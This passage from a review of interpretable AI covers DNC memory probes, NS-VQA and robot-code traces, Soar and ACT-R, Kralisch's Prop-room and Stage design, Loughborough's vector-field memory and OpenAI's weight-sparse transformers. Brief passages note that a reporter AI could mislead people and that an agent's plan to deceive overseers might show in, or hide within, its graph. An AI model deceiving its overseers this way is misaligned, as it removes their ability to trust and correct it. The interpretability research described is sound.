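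Finding a shortest route was much harder. The DNC succeeded on only 55.3% of four-step routes, even though the team had restricted it to existing connections. A visualisation suggested that it explored outwards from both ends until the paths met.

In a block puzzle, the DNC had to rearrange up to six numbered blocks on a 3-by-3 board. It first received several goals, each labelled with a letter and made up of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and was told only later which one to carry out. Graves and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the DNC's moves from the memory rows that held the chosen goal, as they stood just after the DNC wrote them. The classifier predicted the first move, which the DNC might not make until 60 steps later, with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for a guess based on how often each move occurred.

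The team concluded that the DNC had decided on a plan when it stored the goal. The result fits that view but is correlational. The first move depends on the goal and the starting board, so the rows might have held these in a form that let the classifier work out the move. A classifier given the goal and the board directly would have been a better comparison than move frequencies. The researchers who later studied the Sokoban network made that kind of comparison, and also edited the memory to see whether the moves changed. The equivalent test for the DNC would have been to edit a row and see whether the first move changed.

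### Addresses and meanings

The Underground log is easy to follow only because the team translated it. Each row in the DNC's memory is a list of learned numbers, so a reader could see from the log alone that the controller read row 40 after row 12, but not that row 40 concerned Oxford Circus. To translate the rows, the team trained a set of classifiers, used as a probe, on 40,000 examples in which they knew what the DNC had just received when it wrote to a row. Because every memory has an address, researchers know where and when to apply the probe, which is an advantage over an ordinary hidden state. As with the Sokoban network, though, they can find only the concepts they look for.

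People can read the NS-VQA table directly because they chose its words in advance, but this also limits what the table can describe. It has words for only three shapes, so if a picture contained a cone, the scene parser would have to label it as a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, or leave it out. The table takes up less than 100 bytes per picture, while IEP needed at least 20,000 bytes for the picture or its features. Much of what the table leaves out is irrelevant to CLEVR's questions, but it might matter for other questions.

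A memory can be addressable without being readable, and a memory that people can read directly depends on a vocabulary they chose. NS-CL falls between the two designs. People can read its programs, but it represents the meaning of "cube" as a learned direction, which they can check only by testing which objects it picks out. In such tests on CLEVR, it classified object properties with about 99% accuracy.

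### Mistakes that the program inherits

A readable word in the table can still depend on the wrong cue. In one version of CLEVR, the training cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and the cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap the two sets of colours. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below all four networks it was compared with, which scored 68.7% to 78.8%. The scene parser had learned to identify shapes by colour, so it called a red cube a cylinder, much as the X-ray networks had used the letters on an image as a sign of disease.

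The team could locate this fault because the parts were separate. The same question parser and code scored 99.7% with a scene parser trained on ordinary CLEVR pictures. Recognising shapes from greyscale pictures also solved most of the problem, scoring 98.4% without using any pictures from the reversed set. But a user who saw only the trace would see the word "cylinder", with no indication that it partly meant "red". Mao and colleagues say that NS-CL makes the same mistake if it learns its concepts directly from the biased pictures. It scored 98.9% on the reversed set only because they froze the operations it had already learned for extracting shape and colour.

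NS-VQA also had trouble with questions that people wrote in their own words about CLEVR pictures, scoring 67.8% with 500 example programs and 67.0% with 18,000. Poor vision is unlikely to be the main cause, since the pictures came from CLEVR. People's wording is less regular, and some questions may need an operation that the program language lacks. More examples of existing programs would not help with those questions.

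Both teams also tested their systems on less artificial scenes. NS-VQA reached 87.3% accuracy on images from Minecraft, and most of its mistakes came from objects largely hidden behind others. On real photographs, NS-CL did only about as well as ordinary networks, and its team used an existing grammar tool to produce the programs instead of having the system learn to write them.

### Programs for photographs

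Newer systems replace the fixed word list with a language model, which writes Python code, and vision models, which can search for almost any phrase. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) describes two early examples, VisProg and ViperGPT, in which the code calls separate vision tools.

Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, built VALOR, a system of this sort. Its programs can call three tools: one finds every object that matches a noun, one estimates how far away a point is, and one answers a short question about a cropped part of the picture. Marsili and Gkioxari trained the language model to write better programs, then retrained the object finder. The table shows the scores at each stage on four of their eight tests.

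| Test | Better programs | Better object finder as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes and distances in 3D (Omni3D-Bench) | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| General questions (GQA) | 57.6 | 64.4 |
| Spatial relations (VSR) | 70.3 | 75.6 |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 67.6 | 75.9 |

Only the object finder changed between the two columns, so the gains on the last three tests roughly show how much perception errors had hurt performance. In one picture, the original object finder had labelled baseball caps as helmets, an error no program could have corrected. The first test hardly improved, so its main difficulty is probably something else, perhaps the distance estimates or the programs themselves.

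*Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) measures programs and answers separately, because a high score for programs does not guarantee good answers. It reports that 95.1% of its system's programs exactly matched the correct ones.

### Programs for robots

A language model can also write a program that controls a robot. The program moves the robot's arm, whereas the reasons written by the Alpamayo driving models may have little influence on the car's path. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Programs written by human experts succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched this rate on its first attempt when it had only basic functions and no examples of their use.

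The models did better with human-written high-level functions, and better still with perfect information about where objects were. High-level functions also make a program shorter and easier to read, but they hide much of the work. For example, a line that tells the robot to stack the objects in order shows little about how it will grasp them.

Traces helped the models as well as the people. A model that could see error messages and the values its program had printed, such as the estimated position of a cube, could often find its mistake and try again. Fu and colleagues combined this feedback with written descriptions of what had changed in the scene, a library of reusable functions and several candidate programs at each turn. The system matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, though the human-written programs had only one attempt.

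Faulty perception was a problem here too. When the team trained a small model by reinforcement learning, they gave it perfect information about the objects, because otherwise a correct program could fail and receive no reward. On a real robot, which had to rely on its cameras, the trained model lifted a cube in 84% of 25 trials, up from 24% before training, compared with 92% for the human-written program.

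The wording of a request can also affect the success rate. *RoboInspector* (2025) tested eight language models on the same three tasks with two kinds of instruction, and their average success rate differed by 8 to 13 percentage points depending on the kind used. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports better results, though on different tasks. It used general-purpose coding agents to control real robots, with success rates of at least 80% in seven of eight set-ups.

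*CodeActionBench* (2026) records the observations, programs and tool results for 25 robot tasks, so researchers can see how far a failed attempt got. Such a record can show that the arm missed a cup because the program used a wrong position, but not why the language model relied on that position instead of measuring it again, because that step was computed in the model's activations.

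## Proposed architectures with a readable working memory

NS-VQA's table describes a picture and its program lists the steps to an answer, but neither needs to include a goal or a prediction of what will happen next. An agent that acts over time needs both. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole agent of this kind, including how it perceives, remembers and chooses. Some architectures keep the agent's goal, its view of the situation and its next action in a single store that people can read. The established ones rely on rules that people wrote, while newer proposals try to keep the store readable as the agent learns its own concepts.

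### Soar and ACT-R

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R at the same university. In both, working memory holds short symbolic statements, such as "the agent is hungry", and much of the system's knowledge consists of if-then rules. A rule fires when its conditions match the statements in working memory. An invented Soar agent might have three rules:

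- If the agent is hungry and food is visible, propose walking to the food.
- If the agent is hungry and its bag contains food, propose eating from the bag.
- If one proposal takes less time than another, prefer it.

With an apple in sight and bread in the bag, the first two rules each make a proposal, the third favours the bread, and the agent eats it. A log can list every statement that entered or left working memory, every rule that fired and every proposal that lost. This trace is faithful for the same reason an NS-VQA program's trace is. If the rules don't settle a choice, Soar sets up a subgoal to work it out and can store the result as a new rule, which people can also read because it uses the same kind of statements.

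ACT-R also uses numbers, but their meaning is fixed in advance. For example, it retrieves the fact with the highest activation, which depends on how long ago the agent used the fact. Leaving aside context and random noise, the formula is:

activation = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

In ACT-R, each use of a fact adds 1/√t to a sum, where t is the number of seconds since that use. The fact's activation is the natural logarithm of the sum. A fact used 4 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.1), or −0.51. A fact used once, a second ago, has an activation of 0. ACT-R retrieves the second fact because its activation is higher, and a reader of the log can check the arithmetic.

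In a 1997 American military exercise, a Soar program flew about 700 simulated aircraft missions in 48 hours. Psychologists have used ACT-R to reproduce people's response times and mistakes in many experiments. The theory behind ACT-R also shaped tutoring software that follows a pupil's algebra step by step.

The main limit of rule-based systems such as Soar is the labour of writing down their knowledge. The pilot program needed more than 5,000 rules, even though the simulator described the situation in a form the rules could use, so the program never had to interpret a camera image. Rules can mention only what somebody has defined. If the designers of a pilot program left out drones, no rule could respond to one as a drone, and the rules that Soar learned would only recombine the existing vocabulary. A large collection of rules is also hard to extend, because new rules can fire in unforeseen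 situations.

### The Prop-room and the Stage

In *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*, AI safety researcher Robert Kralisch proposes an agent whose vocabulary grows through learning. The design divides the agent's knowledge between two graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. Kralisch uses hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes, so a single edge could link an apple's colour, its age and whether it is safe to eat.

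The Prop-room is the larger graph and changes slowly. It contains the concepts the agent has learned and how they relate, including abstract ones such as forces, numbers and behaviours. It would hold one general concept of a tree, with adjustments for different types, instead of a separate entry for each. It does not store particular places or events. A separate memory would keep maps, unusual objects and scenes that would take too long to rebuild.

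The Stage is a small graph of the current scene. Its nodes stand for the features of the things that are present, and its edges for causal relationships between them. The current objective and the agent's next action are nodes as well. Kralisch took the idea from the way people seem to run a continuous simulation of their surroundings, with more detail for whatever matters to them at the moment. (Workspace theories of the brain also describe a shared store of this sort.) The Stage would go through a repeating cycle:

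1. The system builds a scene from its previous prediction, the latest sensor readings, the objective and a frame of reference, which sets how much of the surroundings to include. It looks for matching concepts in the Prop-room and copies them to the Stage in as much detail as the objective requires.
2. It uses the values it is sure of to narrow down the ones it is not. This is constraint satisfaction, which people also use in a sudoku, where each number they fill in limits what the other squares can contain.
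3. It predicts the next scene, including its own next action, and uses that prediction to choose what the agent does.

In a published conversation with the language model Claude, Robert Kralisch adds that the system would then compare its prediction with the sensor readings and learn from any difference. Each node and edge could have a number for its uncertainty, which would change as the agent made more observations.

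### One step in a search for food

In Kralisch's example, an agent's general goal of finding something to eat becomes the specific goal of reaching a piece of fruit it can see. The details below are invented. The agent lives in a simple grid world and sees a round red object to the east, next to a tree. A river separates the agent from the object, with a bridge to the north. Perception alone gives a 60% chance that the object is an apple and a 40% chance that it is a ball. According to the Prop-room, 80% of apples and 20% of balls lie next to a tree.

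Kralisch has not settled on a formula for combining such evidence, but Bayes's rule would work. It gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the apple and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the ball, so the probability of an apple rises to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%.

| Node on the Stage | After loading | After constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | find food | reach the red object |
| Red object | apple 60%, ball 40% | apple 86%, ball 14% |
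| Square to the east | water, cannot cross | water, cannot cross |
| Bridge | two squares north | two squares north |
| Next action | north, south, east or west | north |

The system then predicts that the agent will be one square from the bridge and that the red object will not have moved. If the object has rolled away by then, it was probably a ball, and the system can learn from the incorrect prediction.

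An observer could read from the Stage that the agent is walking north because its goal is the apple and it cannot cross the water. The observer could also change "bridge" to "water" and check whether the next action changes. The Sokoban researchers had to train probes before they could try anything similar.

The Stage may not be a complete record of the reasons for an action, however. Kralisch writes that the predicted action helps determine what the agent does but need not be the only influence on it, so other parts might affect the action without going through the Stage. The written reasons of the Alpamayo driving models have the same weakness.

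### The argument for building readable agents

In 2023, Kralisch led a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups spend a few months on a research project. The team argued for "inherently interpretable architectures", which people can understand from the start, as an alternative to analysing opaque networks after training. They considered updating an older architecture, since those are also readable, but preferred a new design that would let them study how an agent forms concepts and preferences. They thought the older systems had mostly failed because they were hard to scale up.

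Proponents of these architectures cite modularity as one advantage. If each module has a single job, researchers can trace an output to the module that computed it and study each module separately. Learning also stays more local, whereas training an ordinary network can change weights throughout. The investigators of the Tempe crash relied on modules of this kind.

The team also wanted direct access to the computation. Some researchers have proposed training one AI system to report what another knows, but people would then depend on the reporter, which could mislead them. People do not need a reporter if the agent itself computes with a graph they can read, and even a plan to deceive them would have to appear in that graph. The team conceded that some translation may be unavoidable because the underlying calculations are mathematical. An agent that computed in ordinary language might be too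 inflexible or imprecise.

Their research method was to start with a small system that they definitely understood and enlarge it a little at a time. Before each step, they would predict what the system would learn and how quickly, given its environment, objective and training time. If a prediction failed, they would return to the theory before going further. The steps would become smaller as the system approached human abilities.

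This method is the strongest part of the programme, because researchers can always adjust an explanation written after training to fit what they found. It also doesn't require a Prop-room or a Stage. McCracken and colleagues made this kind of prediction about ordinary networks when they calculated how the number of frequencies should grow with the size of the clock.

A readable graph should also be easier to edit. Kralisch imagines an agent with three objectives, each connected to a node for overall performance. Early in training, researchers could reward the agent for feeding itself, then later cut that objective's connection to the node. The agent could still use what it knew about food for other purposes, but it would no longer treat feeding itself as a goal in its own right. He is not sure that this would work better than letting the agent pick up such habits while pursuing other goals.

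### What would remain unreadable

Kralisch expects that neural networks will probably handle perception once the agent moves beyond its simplest environments. The Stage would then contain the word "apple" but no record of how the network arrived at it. NS-VQA had this problem when its scene parser mistook red cubes for cylinders. Kralisch hopes to limit it by having the network output only simple things, such as objects, movements, colours and sizes, and says that a later version might work without a neural network. A short list of simple outputs is easier to check, but NS-VQA's mistake involved a property as simple as shape.

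The concepts in the Prop-room may be no easier to read. When the agent meets something unfamiliar, it adds a node whose meaning consists entirely of its connections to other nodes. A researcher can easily name a node connected to "round", "red" and "edible", but may have no word for one connected to forty others, half of which the agent also invented. Kralisch acknowledges that reading the Stage requires an adequate understanding of what its nodes and edges refer to, but gaining that understanding is most of the problem.

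The team was interested in the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently advanced agents tend to form similar concepts, but regarded it as something to test. If it is true, many of the learned nodes should match human ideas. Otherwise, a plan to deceive people could be visible on the Stage without anyone recognising it.

Hypergraphs caused difficulties early on because an edge only lists the nodes it joins, which gives no way to place a new object that falls between two known concepts. The team therefore considered representing concepts as regions in a space, where colour might be one dimension and "red" a cluster of points along it. This would help with unfamiliar objects, but people would again have to interpret learned positions, as they do with the learned direction for "cube" in NS-CL.

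Each engineered part could also make the agent less capable. Twenty uncertain nodes with four possible values each have about a trillion combinations, so the Stage has to stay small or the system needs a clever way to search them. A small Stage leaves things out, and Kralisch notes that an object may matter only because of one unusual detail, which a simplified copy would probably omit. He lists the ability to cap how much of the world a scene covers as an advantage for researchers, but the cap would also prevent the agent from making plans that need a wider view.

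He told Claude that the learning methods for the Prop-room "have not been specified yet", and he doubts that he knows enough about the candidates. Several learning processes would run at once and affect one another, so researchers would have to freeze most of them to study the rest. Designing the training environment may be the hardest part. In the same conversation, he warns that an agent can make its concepts more useful either by correcting them or by changing the world to fit them. If the training environment is too simple, the agent may learn to change its surroundings before it understands them.

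The first prototype would combine a small Prop-room and Stage in two-dimensional games or a simplified version of Minecraft, and could receive its data directly, without perception. Kralisch had started work on it when he published the proposal, but he reports no results and writes that he does not strongly expect the architecture to work. Nobody knows yet how much its readability would reduce accuracy or increase labour.

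### Memories as dents in a surface

Researchers at Loughborough University in England propose a readable memory that contains no symbols. They start from a criticism of ordinary networks, which *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a network of 81 neurons. In a Hopfield network, the neurons influence one another until their activations settle into a stable state, called an attractor, which serves as a memory. A network that starts from a distorted version of a stored pattern should settle into the original.

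The team trained the network on six random patterns. Its weights, one for each of the 3,240 pairs of neurons, jointly store all the memories, so nobody can read an individual memory from them. No formula predicts when a small change in the weights will create or destroy a memory. The team analysed the network at successive stages of training and showed that memories appear and disappear suddenly at bifurcations, points where a small change in the weights changes which stable states exist. The same kinds of bifurcation made the network lose memories within one task and when it moved on to another. Losing earlier learning after a change of task is known as catastrophic forgetting.

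The Loughborough alternative is based on a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point, like a weather map showing wind. For a network, the field gives the direction and speed at which its activations will change from every possible state. Training a Hopfield network alters this field indirectly, through the weights. *Dynamical system with plastic self-organized velocity field as an alternative conceptual model* (Janson and Marsden, 2017) proposes a "plastic" field, which changes according to a rule that people choose, without neurons or weights.

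Their simplest version is a landscape in which the system's state, x, always moves downhill. Janson and Marsden compare the landscape to memory foam. Each input, η, leaves a dent at its own position, and the foam slowly recovers:

rate of change of U at x = −g(x − η) − kU

Here U is the height of the foam, g is the bell-shaped profile of a dent, and k sets the rate of forgetting. Dividing U by the elapsed time stops the surface from sinking forever. If k is zero, the result is the average of all the dents so far.

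Suppose the system receives tones of 434, 436 and 490 hertz (vibrations per second), each for the same length of time. With the dent width that Janson and Marsden used for music, the dents at 434 and 436 merge into one that is lowest at 435. This merged dent is 55% as deep as a single full dent, and the one at 490 is 33% as deep. If the next tone is 437, the state slides down to 435, so the system has recognised the tone as another example of the same note. The new tone also deepens that dent a little.

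Anyone can calculate where the next input will be recorded and which memories it will affect. The trace covers the algorithm as well as the stored values, and it is faithful because the slope of the surface moves the state.

### From a flute to the end of black-box AI

Janson and Marsden tested the system on a recording of an amateur flautist playing "Mary had a little lamb" six times. It formed dents at 388, 434 and 490 hertz, close to the standard frequencies of the tune's three notes (392, 440 and 493.9 hertz). Janson and Marsden attribute the differences to the player and the recording. In a second test, they gave the system four successive notes at a time, and it found the most common phrases.

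In 2026, Janson, the physicist Alexander Balanov and colleagues published a prototype in the journal Physica D that combines such a field with what they call a "brain". Loughborough University's announcement, *End of ‘black box’ AI?*, says the prototype learned musical notes and short phrases without supervision, and identified and stored colours from cartoon images. It also says the prototype behaved predictably, formed no false memories and avoided catastrophic forgetting. The announcement suggests that such systems could soon replace black-box AI, but it gives no scores and no comparison with a neural network on the same task. It describes the prototype as relatively simple and in need of scaling up.

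The 2017 model helps explain why the tests provide so little evidence about that larger claim. Its landscape resembles kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method that draws a smooth curve to show how often different values occur. Such a curve is easy to understand because its task is simple, such as showing which notes are common in a tune. Grading a diseased knee or solving a Sokoban level is harder because it requires a long series of intermediate results.

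The researchers also did much of the analysis of the flute music before the system received it. They used a Fourier transform to reduce the sound to one frequency at a time, which is the number that distinguishes the notes. Nobody could yet do the same for the retinal photographs. The researchers also chose the width of a dent, which determines how close two inputs must be to count as the same memory. By their formula, two equally common tones less than about 3.2 hertz apart merge into one. That suits a flute, but the lowest notes on a piano are closer together than this, so the system would confuse them.

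The landscape also becomes harder to inspect as each input contains more numbers. With one number per input, it can be drawn as a curve. With four, Janson and Marsden could no longer draw it directly, so they found its lowest points by starting the system from random positions and seeing where it settled. Checking 100 values for each number would take 100 calculations with one number and 100 million with four. A photograph contains many thousands of numbers, too many to check this way. The rule for making dents would still be clear, but backpropagation is also a clear rule, and the networks it trains are still hard to interpret.

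Loughborough University says that the vector field reflects how the brain processes and stores information. Janson and Kloeden (2020) were more careful in *Mathematical consistency and long-term behaviour of a dynamical system*, saying that the original model does not explain any specific brain mechanism. Balanov says that neural networks are designed in a way that makes it impossible to fully control how they learn and store information. Even if he is right, people can sometimes explain a network whose learning they did not control, as the work on modular addition shows. A more informative test would be to train the Loughborough system on a task that black boxes already do well, such as grading the knee X-rays, and compare its accuracy with theirs.

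## A language model trained with very few connections

Kralisch and the Loughborough researchers hope to make systems readable by replacing much of the neural network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept the network and changed how it was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained a small transformer while forcing nearly all its weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few other parts. They then searched for the circuits behind 20 simple behaviours and worked out three of them by hand.

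### Keeping only the largest weights

The network predicts the next token of Python code. In most of the team's models, the residual stream has 2,048 numbers, or channels, at each token. A neuron in an ordinary, "dense" transformer reads from all the channels and writes to all of them. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron reads from and writes to very few channels.

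After every training step, the program ranks the weights in each matrix by size, ignoring their signs, then keeps a preset number of the largest and changes the rest to zero. If a matrix held only the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02, and the program kept two, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A weight changed to zero can become nonzero again, because each training step adjusts all the weights before the program ranks them. The program keeps every weight at the start of training and usually lowers the number it keeps steadily over the first half.

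A neuron needs ten connections to use a concept that is spread over ten channels, but only one if the concept has its own channel. Training with few connections therefore tends to keep concepts separate rather than in superposition.

The team also added a dense table that scores each possible next token from the latest token alone. This table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights don't have to learn which pairs of tokens are common.

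### Twenty tasks and a search for circuits

Each of the 20 tasks asks the network to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For example, it has to:

- close a string with a single or a double quotation mark
- close a list with one square bracket or two
- follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set, or `+=` if it holds a string
- continue a loop with `in` if it is a "for" loop, or a colon if it is a "while" loop

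To find the circuit for a task, the team divided the network into nodes. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes.

The search, called pruning, gives every node a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over ordinary code, so it no longer carries information about the current input. A training procedure adjusts the switches to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty for every node left on. The team usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86% every time. The procedure also rescales the circuit's final scores, because pruning often leaves them too confident or not confident enough. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this adjustment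 is justified in general.

### How the network closes a string

A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. The opening mark activates one residual channel if it is single and another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other gives the type, positive for double and negative for single.
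3. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token.
4. The copied type raises the score of the matching closing mark.

In the attention head, every earlier token has a key and a value, and the last token has a query, all of which are single numbers. The head multiplies the query by each key, converts the products into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The quote detector supplies the keys and the type neuron supplies the values. The query is a positive number that hardly changes.

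The table shows how this works for `print("hello world`, with invented numbers and a query of 2.

| | `print` | `("` | `hello` | `world` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (quote detector) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Value (type) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query × key | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The head passes on about 1, so the network closes the string with a double quotation mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would have been −1 and the head would have passed on about −1. The circuit needs a separate neuron as the key because the type neuron's negative value for a single mark would turn the head's attention away from the token it has to find.

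The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could find the circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first. One of its nodes keeps its meaning in ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The team chose this node because it was unusually clear, but some other nodes respond to more than one thing.

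### Testing the circuits

Gao and colleagues tested whether sparsity helped by comparing a sparse and a dense network that predicted ordinary code equally well. After pruning both networks for each task, they found that the sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. A different method of searching the dense network might narrow the gap, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that dense language models also have circuits with few neurons.

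To test the circuits, the team then fixed every other node at its average value, and the circuits still did their tasks. When the team instead fixed only the circuits' nodes at their averages and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed. The second result is more informative because pruning had already selected the nodes for their ability to do the task alone.

The bracket task was a better test because the circuit's method predicts specific mistakes. The network has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. But the average also depends on the text's length. In this invented example, the signal is 1 for each open bracket and the cutoff is 0.15.

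| Code so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | nested (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in their network. They confirmed the long-list mistake in the complete network as well as the pruned circuit, and a similar attack fooled dense networks of comparable ability. This is strong evidence for the averaging step, because the explanation predicted errors that the team had not used to find the circuit.

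### Where the explanation is partial

The description of the bracket circuit is incomplete. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team also omitted 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. To simplify the account, they removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, but they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition.

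The explanation of how the network tracks a variable's type is even rougher. Suppose the code sets a variable named `current` to an empty set. One attention head copies the name "current" to the token that creates the set. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type forward, so the network can predict `.add`. The team believes the network works this way but did not completely separate the mechanism into parts that each have a single meaning.

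The team explained only these three tasks by hand, chosen because their circuits looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. They acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which swapping any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing should not change the result. Some nodes carry information in the exact size of their activation, so labelling them "on" or "off" is not enough. The bracket signal, for example, has to take different values for code outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

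### What sparsity costs

Making a network sparser without changing its total size produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because more connections were possible during training and each neuron ended up with fewer. However, the team could not keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

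Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks are about 16 times as fast as all the other units combined. Training also wastes computation because it starts with a dense network and keeps calculating updates for weights that it then sets to zero.

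Better software could make sparse networks of this kind more efficient, but Gao and colleagues expect that they will never match dense ones, even on hardware designed for sparse networks. They consider it infeasible to build a leading language model this way.

### Linking a sparse network to a dense one

Since people will keep using dense networks, the team tried to use a sparse network to explain one. They trained the sparse network alongside "bridges", pairs of functions that translate activations between the two networks, and placed a bridge before every attention layer and every layer of neurons. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one network and finish in the other, for making the same predictions as the dense network.

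The team tested this with a sparse network and a dense one, each with four layers. They gave both a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse network's "quote type" channel to its value for a single one. The bridge converted this into a change in the dense network's activations, and the dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line begins with a word such as "while" and therefore must end with a colon. This also made the dense network more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

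These interventions show that the bridges can find directions that affect the dense network's output, but not that the dense network computes the quote type with the same circuit. The team tried only two examples, chose the channels by hand and calls the results preliminary.

### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with his own code and networks trained on simple stories. Sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of his three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse networks did, and the difference was smaller.

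Drori then found several signs that the circuits did not match what the full network does. He made up a nonsense task in which the right next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit that was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the network presumably never learned. Some nodes also responded to different things in the pruned network than in the original.

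His clearest example involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the pruning examples, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matched the sex of the first name or the one opposite to the sex of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed almost completely on sentences with two men or two women, although the complete network gave the right word an average probability of 81%. The circuits that failed used a rule that worked on the pruning examples but that the complete network did not use.

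Drori explains one way a tiny circuit can appear to work. The network rescales its activations before the final step. Pruning removes most of the activity, so the rescaling amplifies what remains and can let a few weak nodes determine the answer. When he kept the original scaling, the circuits became much larger, but they did not consistently behave more like the complete network.

Drori set inactive nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI fixed them at their averages. He says that OpenAI's method might have given more faithful circuits, and that his results count against the pruning method rather than sparse training. The mistakes with brackets are harder to dismiss, because they occurred in the complete network. But the sizes of the other circuits, and the 16-fold difference, depend on pruning, so they are weaker evidence that people can understand the networks.

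### Later work and larger models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. Their program set a weight to zero and found the tokens where predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those tokens, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A rule counted only if it reliably accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text.

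By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's network and 9.6% in Drori's sparse network had a good description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense networks. This supports the claim that sparse training itself makes networks easier to read, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks still lacked a good description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

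A network can also be sparse in its activity instead of its connections. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer network on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer but only eight active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy whether the neuron would be active, compared with 61% for a dense network. The dense network needed only an eighth as many neurons to predict text equally well. For 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the sparse network's prediction, and the median circuit had 12. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, while OpenAI's cover a whole task.

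Removing weights from a trained network may not make its computation easier to trace. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that doing so made the weights of an image network more modular, but not its computation. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues instead replaced each dense matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This creates new units between the two matrices, and each unit connects to few inputs and few outputs.

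They did this for all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, then adjusted the remaining weights. The resulting network predicted text about as well as a sparse network of similar size that they had trained from scratch, and they used less than 1% as much training text to make it. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found in the network trained from scratch did almost no harm, so those circuits failed the test that OpenAI's had passed. This does not refute OpenAI's result, because Yan and colleagues used their own training run and a different way of selecting circuits. But it suggests that OpenAI's result may not carry over easily to other networks.

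Both GPT-2 networks had about 27 million nonzero weights in these matrices. Yan and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as a challenge to keep sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

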